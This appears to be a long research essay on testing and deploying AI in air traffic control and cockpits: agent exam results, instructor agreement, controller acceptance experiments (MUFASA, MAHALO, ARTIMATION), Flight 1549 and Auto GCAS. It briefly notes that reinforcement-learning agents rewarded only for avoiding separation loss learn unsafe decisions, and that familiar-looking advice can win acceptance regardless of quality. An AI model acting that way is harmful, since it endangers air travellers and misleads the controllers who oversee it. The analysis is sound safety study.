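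Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit heights. Hawk did not guarantee this, and in January three of its aircraft missed their exit heights, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found its plans short-term and not fully developed. The developers changed Hawk's rules to give exit heights more priority, spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor described a consistent method of planning ahead.

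Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues refer to the three exercises used to assess the agents, which suggests that both rounds used the same ones. If so, Hawk's developers had detailed criticism of its performance on the same traffic it would face again. The rule changes seem general enough to help with other traffic, but new exercises would test that better.

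Computing power affected at least one of the January results. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic control industry's trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the researchers had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. It then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon, who doesn't name the agent, thinks its design was sound but its code was too slow. That is a fair point about the design, but the result is still fair because an agent would also have to keep up with real traffic.

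Safety was the competency that neither agent passed, although both kept aircraft separated throughout. Falcon's assessor reported "no losses of separation in any of the exercises" but found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance, with headings added afterwards, and six failures to ensure separation. Hawk was unsatisfactory on safety in both January and August, and the paper does not specify which assessment the assessor's comment comes from.

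Six failures in 90 minutes is four an hour. If only one in a hundred led to a loss of separation, a sector under Hawk's control would have a loss about every 25 hours. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and exam traffic probably contains more conflicts than an ordinary afternoon, so this isn't a forecast of how Hawk would do over London. But it shows why three exercises without a loss are very weak evidence of safety, and why instructors look for the mistakes that come before a loss.

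### How far the instructors agree

Replacing a measured distance with expert opinion is only worthwhile if experts broadly agree. To test this, the researchers collected 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents, and replayed them in the digital twin. At least seven instructors scored each run independently.

The researchers report two main measures of agreement. One is Spearman's rho, which compares how two instructors' scores rank the runs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.59. Ignoring ties, two instructors with that correlation would put any two runs in the same order roughly seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if they scored at random.

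Kendall's W looks at all the instructors together. If they agree, some runs collect high ranks from everyone and others collect low ones, so the runs' totals differ widely. If they disagree, the totals even out. W can range from 0 to 1, and here it was 0.64. That may look like a second piece of evidence, but when every instructor ranks the same runs without ties, the two measures are linked by a formula:

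W = (1 + (m − 1) × average rho) / m

Here m is the number of instructors. With seven instructors and an average rho of 0.59, W is 0.65, almost exactly the value the researchers found. If seven instructors scored at random, the expected W would be about 0.14, not 0.

The researchers also shuffled the scores many times to see how much agreement chance would produce, and the instructors' actual agreement was clearly higher. The instructors were not noticeably less consistent when scoring machines than when scoring trainees. This matters because an instructor might have no settled idea of what good control by a machine looks like.

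So instructors are responding to real features of the runs, and they apply much the same standard to both kinds of controller. But with a figure of 0.59, they could still often disagree about individual runs. The figure is also little guide to the final verdict, which one assessor reaches by reading other people's reports. The test did not measure how often two assessors would disagree about whether Hawk should pass.

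Rankings can also hide differences in strictness. If one instructor always marked a grade lower than another, their rankings would match perfectly even though their grades differed on every run. The researchers partly addressed this by calculating an intraclass correlation, which counts such differences, and they report similar results.

A more basic problem is that people can agree and be wrong. The instructors teach the same course at the same college, so if the course overrated some technique, they would probably all overrate it, and agreement would go up. To show that the instructors' judgements are a good guide to safety, researchers would need to find that the decisions they criticise lead to trouble more often than the ones they approve.

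The digital twin could help test whether instructors' criticisms predict which clearances go wrong. According to Pepper and colleagues, it can generate realistic variations in climb and speed from records of past flights, and run up to 200 times faster than real time. At that speed a 30-minute exercise takes nine seconds, so researchers could replay one of Hawk's criticised clearances a thousand times, with different winds and climb rates, in two and a half hours. If the criticisms proved predictive, that would be much stronger support for the exam than a higher correlation between instructors. The exam does not yet use this variation, but the team plans to design exercises that do.

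Expert time is another limitation, since seven instructors watching 19 half-hour runs each would spend more than 66 hours in total. *ASTRA* (2026) presents a training simulator that plays the pilots automatically, and argues that current controller training lacks objective, scalable assessment. Automatic scoring would take less expert time, but Falcon would have passed on safety if the score had counted only losses of separation. Pepper and colleagues also doubt that automated tests are enough on their own, because they miss the judgements that trained controllers make about a situation.

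### Is the exam testing safety or resemblance to people?

An exam like this could favour machines that imitate controllers over ones that control traffic better. Falcon kept every aircraft separated and delivered them as agreed, yet failed three of the four competencies. Carvell and colleagues say it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable ones that NATS teaches. They also say Hawk scored higher for controlling because its rules came partly from experts, which made its technique more recognisable.

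This complaint is strongest where human technique makes up for human weaknesses. A controller with fourteen aircraft can't watch one climb continuously, so it makes sense to stop B at 29,000 feet. A machine could clear B to 35,000 and check its height at every radar update, about every six seconds. If B had reached only 26,000 feet after two minutes, rather than the expected 28,000, the machine could tell it to stop at 29,000, which B would need another three minutes to reach. On most days B would climb quickly and never have to level off, which saves fuel.

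However, the machine's plan only works if the crew receives the new instruction and acts on it in time. The radio or the machine could fail, another transmission could block the message, or a busy crew could respond late. Faster calculation solves none of these problems, so a machine has the same reason as a human controller to arrange aircraft so that they stay safe if the next instruction is late or never arrives.

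An exam in which no radio fails can't be used to estimate the risk from such failures. Someone who prefers to judge by outcomes could reasonably argue that the failures are rare and that the fuel saved might be worth the risk, but they would need that estimate to support the argument.

The reply is weaker for the controlling grade. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers dislike optimised paths because they often look erratic and can be hard to put into standard radio phrases. Both are good reasons as long as crews receive instructions by voice and a person may have to take over from the machine. They would matter much less if a machine sent instructions digitally and kept control of the sector, though its failure would then be more serious.

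Hawk and Falcon's safety grades are therefore the most convincing part of the results. Falcon's grade for controlling is weaker evidence that its decisions were bad, because the grade partly reflects what NATS teaches people to do. The grades don't show whether an individual controller would prefer a machine that solves conflicts in their own style.

### Newer agents and harder tests

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, is designed to address the instructors' concern about uncertainty. As Kent and colleagues describe it, Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour, then repeats the simulation with different winds, with pilots who respond late, and with 15 minutes of lost radio contact in which every aircraft follows its last instruction. In the example, this should catch the clearance to 35,000, because some of the simulated climbs would be too slow.

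When Mallard finds a conflict, it tries solutions from a ranked list based on controllers' expertise. It might move aircraft sideways or descend one of them, and after each attempt it simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts. It can combine up to three changes. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a person. The researchers count this outcome as a failure.

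Mallard can do this quickly partly because it assumes simpler airspace, in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes 7 miles apart and stay within 1 mile of their lane. Aircraft in neighbouring lanes therefore remain at least 5 miles apart. The method is unsuitable for severe weather that forces aircraft off the lanes, and its safety checks can be no better than the simulator that performs them.

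UK controllers and instructors who went through example situations with the researchers said Mallard's reasoning broadly resembled their own and its proposals were sound. Early tests on a few exam scenarios were also encouraging, but Kent and colleagues had not yet given Mallard the full exam, so there is no result to compare with Hawk's.

Learning agents are further from safe practice. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that earn more reward. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, criticise earlier work that penalised agents only for losing separation. Such training does not discourage the clearance to 35,000 if it usually works, and agents can learn decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe.

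Their own agent receives a penalty as soon as it predicts that two aircraft will pass too close. For aircraft less than 150 miles apart, the penalty is

(1 − d/150) × e^(−(s/5)²)

where d is the current distance between them in nautical miles and s is the smallest distance predicted if they continue as they are. Two aircraft that are 75 miles apart and heading for a collision give a penalty of 0.5. If the agent predicts that they will pass 5 miles apart, the penalty is 0.18, and at 10 miles it is only 0.009. The agent therefore learns to act early and leave a margin. But the formula uses a single prediction, so a 10-mile gap earns almost no penalty even if the prediction is very uncertain.

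In 100 tests with two aircraft at the same height, the agent lost separation once, while a version that chose from a larger set of turns lost it nine times. The better version still gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, about one every 22 seconds, for only two aircraft. A controller who gave instructions that often would have little radio time left for other aircraft.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which an agent reached its target while staying out of a no-fly zone. A trainee could achieve the same kind of result without having done anything to ensure it.

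A learning agent might also need a different exam. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching case set in an imagined future in which such an agent has passed Machine Basic Training and is advising a controller on live traffic. It points out that a supervisor can ask a trainee to explain a decision but may not be able to get a comparable explanation from a neural network. An instructor who sees Hawk make a mistake can trace it to a rule. With a learned policy, good performance in three exercises might reflect sound technique or habits that happened to suit the traffic in those exercises, and nobody can tell which by reading the program.

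The exam omits the communication competency, which was a weakness of the language models in one study. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as the controller for a recorded light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. The models sounded like controllers but often got the operational content wrong. One began answering "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot a new frequency. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it did better, which suggests that early mistakes were causing later ones. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a system that chose perfect headings but gave them to the wrong aircraft would be dangerous, and Machine Basic Training would not detect the problem.

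NATS and its partners also planned a trial for 2026 using live traffic. In the plan that Karp and Iannotta describe, an agent receives the same information as the controllers at the London Area Control Centre, but its instructions go only to simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers can then compare its decisions with the controllers' decisions. The trial would expose the agent to traffic that nobody designed as a test. Instructors would still need to judge the decisions, because most ordinary half-hours end without a loss of separation, whether or not the controller ensured that the aircraft stayed apart.

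## Whether controllers accept machine solutions that match their own or are explained

Two controllers can keep a flight to Dallas clear of one to Detroit in different ways. One may send the Dallas flight behind the other aircraft, because that leaves little to watch afterwards. The other may turn both aircraft a few degrees so that neither flies much further than planned. If software proposes the first solution, the second controller has to decide whether to drop a plan that would have worked.

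Strategic conformance is how closely a machine's way of solving a problem matches that of the person it advises. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, separates the product (the solution) from the process (the strategy behind it). If software sends the Dallas flight behind because this burns the least fuel, it matches the first controller's product but not their process. Software that shares out the delay, as the second controller does, matches that controller's process but might give different headings. Experiments usually match products, because a controller sees only the product and has to infer the process from it, as people do with colleagues.

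Transparency is how far a system shows the reasons for its output. It can vary independently of conformance. For example, a system may suggest the heading a controller would have chosen without explaining why. But the effects of transparency and conformance are easy to confuse, because advice that matches a controller's plan may seem to need no explanation. Researchers therefore give each controller both matching and non-matching advice, each with less and with more explanation, to test whether a match matters less once the advice is explained.

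### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Software that gives advice matching an individual controller's solutions is hard to build. A European project called MUFASA avoided the need for it by recording controllers' solutions and later presenting them as the machine's.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them at the end of their training. In the first week, they solved short traffic exercises by hand. Each conflict came up four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the points on it. In the fourth week, the controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. It proposed either the controller's own earlier solution, which the researchers called conformal, or a colleague's different solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. The researchers told them that the advice would always solve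 the conflict but might not be the best solution. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

| Response | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) had reported the same pattern in an early paper on the experiment, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*.

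Both kinds of advice came from people, looked the same on the screen and kept the aircraft apart, so the match with the controller's own solution is the most obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every conflict favoured some solutions over others. A controller's own solution would often be one of these, while the researchers picked the colleague's because it was different. Some controllers may have rejected the colleague's solution because it was clumsy, and might have done so whatever their own style.

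The simulator also kept every aircraft at one altitude, so controllers could resolve conflicts only by turning aircraft or changing their speed. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (Aerospace, 2025), a review of 16 papers, cites two studies in which controllers preferred to change an aircraft's altitude. MUFASA's advice could not reflect that preference, even when it replayed a controller's own solutions.

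Heavy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as matching the controller's own solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. The researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, some of the acceptance in the table reflects haste rather than the quality of the advice.

MUFASA also tested a rule closer to autonomous AI. In one condition an advisory lapsed after 15 seconds unless the controller accepted it, and in the other it took effect unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers found no difference and combined the results. However, controllers typically answered within five or six seconds, so advisories seldom lapsed or took effect by default. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how controllers would respond to a system that acts without waiting for them.

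### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The most surprising result was that controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions when these were replayed to them. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, gives 61 rejections in 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent. Westin's thesis gives 64, or 25 per cent, which fits its total of 337 acceptances out of 512 advisories.

Controllers rejected 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions, but they would presumably have rejected about a quarter of these solutions even if every one had matched the controller's own. The mismatch therefore accounts for less than half of the rejections. A rejection also isn't a reliable sign that a solution is bad, since controllers sometimes rejected solutions they had chosen themselves a few weeks earlier.

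The researchers suspected that the controllers were inconsistent, were biased against advice from a machine, or couldn't tell from the display what the advice was for. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times in disguised form. How consistent the controllers were depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right, but 11 were consistent in the broader choice of whether the aircraft they turned went behind or in front of the other.

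That standard was lenient. The three controllers who failed it had split evenly, so the other 11 needed only three matching solutions out of four. Someone choosing between "behind" and "in front" by coin toss would meet it 62.5 per cent of the time, or about nine people in 14. More impressively, ten of the 14 gave four matching solutions on at least one of the descriptions, although with four descriptions, a few would do so by luck.

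A replay could therefore pass behind, as the controller usually does, but turn the aircraft by an amount or in a direction the controller wouldn't choose that day. This makes inconsistency a plausible reason for the rejections in Ireland, but the follow-up can't confirm it because it tested different people.

The test of bias against machines was much weaker. Five experienced controllers received advisories that the researchers attributed either to another controller or to automation. A technical fault left complete simulator data for only four of them, but the researchers had recorded all five controllers' acceptances by hand. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, leaving too few rejections to compare the two labels. The one they rejected was a conformal solution labelled as automated, which is consistent with a bias against machines but isn't enough to show one.

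In their questionnaires, the controllers tended to favour the human as the source of safer and more efficient advice, although the solutions were identical. This preference was strongest, at 19 per cent, when they were asked which source had solved conflicts more as they would have. Some had also accepted advice they disagreed with. One said they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions, which was reasonable, since the researchers had promised that every suggestion was safe.

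The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. Both drew a ring around the selected aircraft and marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. The simpler version marked these headings only for the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version covered every speed the aircraft could fly, so the marked areas became triangles that also showed where the other aircraft was and how close it was.

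The trainees said the triangles helped them understand why the system had suggested a solution, though they also found them cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal solutions and 12 of 18 others, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible reason the triangles didn't increase acceptance is that they showed which turns were possible, but not why the system preferred one safe turn to another.

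### Personal, group and optimised advice

A replay shows roughly what perfect imitation could achieve, but working software would have to learn a controller's style from data. MAHALO, a later European project, set out to build such software. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it in Italy and Sweden, as they describe in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 controllers and analysed results from 32, excluding two because of errors in their data.

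Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six exercises six times. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an agent that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The advice came from one of three models. The personal model was meant to match the individual controller, and the group model was meant to match all the controllers in the study. The optimised model was not based on their habits and was designed to keep aircraft separated with as little detour as possible.

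The group model was a neural network trained on pictures of the traffic display, paired with the turns that controllers had chosen. The researchers also planned to train a network for each controller but had too little data, so they looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal models by hand. This was difficult because most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. MAHALO's results for personal advice therefore depend on how well the researchers identified each controller's style, and don't show that software can learn a controller's style.

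The experiment paired each of the three models with three levels of explanation, making nine combinations. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added the diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added a short text giving the reason for the turn and the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with the aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

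Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only those in Sweden could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. The researchers therefore also measured how far controllers altered the advised separation. If the advice aimed for 8 miles and the controller's version produced 7, the change was 1 mile.

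| Country and conflict | Agreement ratings | Average change to the advised separation, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference between models | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
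| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group above optimised | Significantly larger for optimised than for the other two |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers altered the personal advice three times as much as the optimised advice. In the same conflict in Sweden, controllers altered the optimised advice nearly three times as much as the personal advice, but the differences between individual models there were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which is a generous summary of these results. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary in the European Commission's research database, more cautiously says the effect was not "in a uniform direction".

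Part of the reason is that the optimised advice, which was optimal only under the settings its designers had chosen, was quite different in the two countries. The Italian version aimed for a separation of about 7 miles, used small turns of around 15 degrees, and appeared 20 seconds into the exercise. The Swedish version aimed for more than 10 miles and appeared after about a minute and a half.

In the first Italian conflict, controllers also rated the optimised solution as more like their own than the personal one. This partly supports the idea that a match matters, because the personal models may have failed to match. But the evidence relies on controllers' ratings of similarity, and people may call a solution similar because they like it. The earlier Swedish controllers had rated identical advice as more like their own when they thought it came from a person.

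The recordings from the first session are better evidence, because the controllers made those decisions before they saw any advice. The researchers divided each country's controllers into two groups by how close their usual separation was to the distance the optimised model aimed for. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the fullest explanation, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other. The corresponding medians in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

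With seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation, this comparison allowed 84 tests, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences, and in ten of them the closer group responded more favourably. The tests overlap because they involve the same people, but the pattern is fairly convincing. It suggests that how much room a controller likes to leave between aircraft is a large part of what they mean by their own way of solving a conflict.

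### When explanations lower agreement

The researchers had expected fuller explanations to make controllers more favourable towards the advice. They found no overall effect of transparency, and if anything controllers responded less favourably when explanations were fuller. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with the group model rose as explanations became fuller, while agreement with the personal and optimised models fell.

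A controller who likes to leave 7 miles between aircraft might look at a line showing a right turn and find it sensible. If the text then says that the turn aims for 10.5 miles, the controller can see that the aircraft will fly further than necessary, and will probably reduce the turn. The explanation helps the controller understand the advice better, but it also gives them a reason to change it.

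CORDIS rightly concludes from this that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice. A designer who judges explanations by whether they raise acceptance would count the controller's correction as a failure. But MAHALO couldn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because which advice was good depended partly on each controller's preferences.

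Another European project, ARTIMATION, tried more detailed explanations. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports a test with 21 people, most of them controller instructors or students about to leave their training centre. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

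The simplest display showed the chosen paths and the instructions needed to fly them. A second added a heat map over these, with green for areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red for conflicts. A third presented the solution as a storyboard, including a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which a controller could still act. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use.

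All 11 experts preferred the plain solution, saying it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. The students liked the look of the heat map, but six of the ten chose the plain version for future use. Across both groups, people reported understanding the plain solution better than the storyboard, which was the most elaborate explanation. Trust was about the same with all three. A measure of brain activity suggested that experts were drawn to the storyboard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

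The test conditions favoured the explanations, because participants had no other aircraft to manage while reading them. But most of the experts were instructors with long practice in finding solutions themselves and little training with the new displays, so their preference might weaken as they use the displays more.

Most participants thought the machine's proposals were good, but said that a proposal that differed from their own made them think twice or doubt their plan. Students mentioned this more often than experts, who tended to assume that their own solution was better. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution that was not his own, because he might be unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. Explaining why the turn is efficient would not address his concern about what happens after the decision.

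### Should the machine imitate the controller?

MUFASA's results provide a practical argument for AI that imitates the controllers it works with, because a better solution achieves nothing if the controller rejects it. At MUFASA's rates, controllers accept about four familiar solutions for every three unfamiliar ones, so an unfamiliar solution would have to be about a third better to make up for the rejections.

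The problem with this argument is that software that copies a controller's solutions can't improve on them. Suppose an unfamiliar turn would save 40 kilograms of fuel compared with the controller's usual one. If the controller accepts such turns 56.6 per cent of the time, the software saves about 23 kilograms per conflict on average. Software that suggests the usual turn saves no fuel, even if the controller always accepts it. It may save the controller some effort, and MUFASA's controllers did respond a second faster. Westin accepts that conformal solutions are not necessarily better, and expects the benefit to come from people's willingness to use the system.

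Software that copies a controller also cannot provide an independent second opinion. A controller who tends to expect heavy aircraft to climb faster than they do will sometimes clear one through another's height too late. Software trained on that controller's clearances would learn the same habit, and its matching solutions would look like confirmation. Westin also warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. A manufacturer could therefore raise acceptance of mediocre software by making its solutions familiar.

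Unfamiliar solutions can still be bad. Instructors had sound reasons to criticise some of Falcon's solutions, and a controller who always passes one aircraft behind another may be choosing a solution that will work without further instructions. If a habit has a safety reason, designers can make it a requirement for every solution, whichever controller is on duty. If it is only a preference, such as turning left when right would do equally well, the software may as well match it. Habits that disadvantage other people are harder to judge. For example, leaving 10 miles between aircraft when 7 would be safe makes passengers fly further. The lower workload might justify that on a busy afternoon, but the controller's preference alone does not.

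Controllers also work in teams. They hand traffic to one another during a shift, and the person taking over has to understand what the previous one was doing. If each controller's software copies that controller's style, the machine's behavior may change at each handover. Westin notes that training in such jobs deliberately brings people's working styles closer together. An autonomous system would make the problem worse, because it might still be following one controller's preferences after another had taken over.

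Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, draw on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION and reject pure imitation. They recommend optimising solutions while taking individual preferences into account. One way to do this is to score each safe solution for how well it matches the controller and how efficient it is, and then combine the scores:

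score = w × match + (1 − w) × efficiency

Here w is the weight given to the match. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controller's usual turn scores 1.0 for match and 0.4 for efficiency, the most efficient turn scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a turn in between scores 0.8 on both. With w at 0.5, the totals are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, so the software proposes the turn in between. The Aerospace survey describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues that used this kind of weighting. Controllers liked the conformal advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely efficient advice less. If that holds more widely, software could depart a little from a controller's habits without losing much acceptance.

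The survey also describes two controllers who differed sharply. One almost never deviated from their own strategy and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions when they seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to generalize from, but a single weight for everyone would probably suit one of them badly. Letting controllers set their own preferred separation, within safe limits, would be simpler, and the MAHALO researchers suggest something similar.

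MUFASA's follow-up makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the software would first match the controller closely and then gradually suggest more efficient solutions as the controller came to trust it. This would avoid the problem that people need to use a system to learn to trust it, but won't use it until they do. But controllers would trust the software because its solutions resembled their own, which is no evidence that its later, different advice is good. They would at least need to know that the advice was changing, and to see how the new solutions turned out.

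Explanations could supply some of that evidence, though probably not in the forms researchers have tried so far. MAHALO's text gave the goal of the machine's solution and ARTIMATION's displays showed the alternatives it had evaluated, but neither compared the machine's solution with the controller's plan. A controller who intends to leave 10 miles between aircraft might be persuaded by a message that 7 would still be safe in the strongest forecast wind and would save the flight 40 seconds. The MAHALO researchers name this kind of comparison as the next step.

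To decide when to explain a solution, the software would need a rough prediction of what the controller was going to do, which a personal model is meant to provide. Such a model might be more useful for this than for deciding what to propose. The software could show only a heading when the machine's solution matched the prediction, and add the one fact most likely to matter when it didn't. This would also suit the experts who found the full displays too slow.

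Many of ARTIMATION's participants thought the detailed explanation displays had more promise in training than in live traffic control. In training, a controller could replay a conflict and see why the machine had solved it differently. Two of them warned against introducing the displays too early, because trainees might copy the machine's strategy before developing their own.

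## Judgement in the cockpit when rules do not settle the matter

Airline crews have rules and checklists for almost everything they do, and on most flights these are enough. Judgement means deciding well when they aren't. US law allows captains to break flight rules in an emergency but doesn't specify which rules or how far they may depart from them, so captains have to judge that during the emergency.

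Judgement also comes into ordinary landings. Suppose an airline tells its crews to go around if, below 1,000 feet, the aircraft is more than 10 knots above its target speed. At 700 feet, a gust pushes one flight 12 knots above target for two seconds. The speed is already falling, the runway is long and dry, and a thunderstorm will reach the airport in ten minutes. The rule requires a go-around, but it exists to stop aircraft from landing too fast, which this one isn't going to do, and a second approach might run into the storm.

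*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) describes an EASA survey that asked people to imagine an AI system that starts a go-around automatically when a limit is about to be exceeded. One respondent, an aviation professional, objected that even with one limit exceeded, a pilot could "decide wisely to continue the approach". Pilots could override the imagined system, which partly answers the objection, but they would have only seconds to do it, close to the ground.

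The airline still has good reason for its rule. A tired crew that wants to get home can persuade itself that any excess speed will be brief, and a fixed limit protects passengers from that reasoning. Good judgement therefore includes following some rules that look unnecessary at the time. A machine that ignored a limit whenever its forecast was favourable would have the same weakness as the tired crew.

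### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet and came down in the Hudson River three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. Everyone survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied the crew's decisions in detail in its report, which the FAA hosts (NTSB, 2025).

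The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. It was three pages long, and one step called for a speed of 300 knots, which the pilots knew they could not reach from their low altitude. They completed about a third of the checklist and never got to the part about landing on water.

The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, departed from the checklist's order in one important way. He immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although this was the eleventh step. This kept the flight computers' stall protection working. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome, and that the crew would not have reached that step in time if they had followed the checklist in order.

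He also had to choose where to land. To find out whether the aircraft could have reached an airport, investigators had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator. They discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or malfunctions. In the remaining 15, the pilots turned towards a runway as soon as the engines failed.

| Runway | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
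| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro, New Jersey, runway 19 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 8 of 15 |

These pilots knew beforehand what would happen. Sullenberger had to realise that both engines had failed, find out how badly, keep the aircraft at a safe speed and compare the places he might land. When investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for this, the simulated return to runway 13 failed. They tried the delay only once, which is weak evidence on its own, but losing time and height could only have made a return harder.

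MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. He could have done so only by turning back before he had time to establish that he needed to. Airbus told investigators that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible, but that the pilots had made the right decision.

Even turning back immediately was risky. If every failed attempt had killed everyone aboard, an immediate turn would have saved 53 per cent of them on average, or 71 per cent using only the runway 13 results. The river was the better choice if the captain could expect a landing there to save a larger share. He couldn't calculate those odds, but he was confident that a water landing would be survivable. He also testified that turning back would be "an irrevocable choice". If the aircraft then fell short of the runway, it would come down in the city because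 it would have nowhere else to land.

The good outcome doesn't prove that the captain chose well, either. In 12 usable simulated ditchings, the pilots aimed to hit the water at the half-degree angle that engineers had assumed when certifying the aircraft. In 11 of them, the aircraft hit at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 hit at 3.4 degrees and damaged its fuselage. If the fuselage had broken apart, many people might have died, but the river would still have been the right choice given what he knew, just as the 757's descent at Überlingen was.

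### What a faster decision-maker could have known

Equipment partly determines what a pilot can know in time. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) gave the same emergency to an automated flight planner. The planner first estimates the area the aircraft can glide to and lists the runways in it. It then scores each runway on eight measures. Length, width, instrument approach quality and distance from the edge of the glide area each have a weight of 0.15, while headwind, crosswind, surface and airport facilities each have a weight of 0.10. The planner then works out the shortest path the aircraft can fly to the highest-scoring runway, and tries the next one if the aircraft can't glide that far.

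All this took less than a second. The planner found that the aircraft could reach LaGuardia if it began the approach within about 16 seconds. Atkins measured this delay from the aircraft's highest point, about 19 seconds after the birds hit, so the deadline was about 35 seconds after the strike. The simulated return failed with the same delay of about 35 seconds.

With such a planner on board, turning back might have been the better decision. An autonomous system that had the answer within a second also couldn't be excused on the grounds that a person would have needed 35. But the planned path did not guarantee a safe landing, because the planner assumed a steady wind and a perfectly flown glide. The pilots in the simulator failed to land in seven of their 15 attempts.

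The planner was also limited to a database of runways, so it could never have suggested the Hudson. Once no runway was within reach, it could report only that the aircraft had to land somewhere other than an airport. Sullenberger judged the river by much the same standards as a runway, including whether it was long, wide and smooth enough. Engineers could add stretches of water to the database, but they can only add the kinds of place they have thought of.

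### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one of two systems already in service that take over from pilots. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes how it works. The system monitors the aircraft's position and motion relative to the ground, but acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. It then rolls the wings level and climbs at five times the force of gravity. It uses fixed logic and no machine learning.

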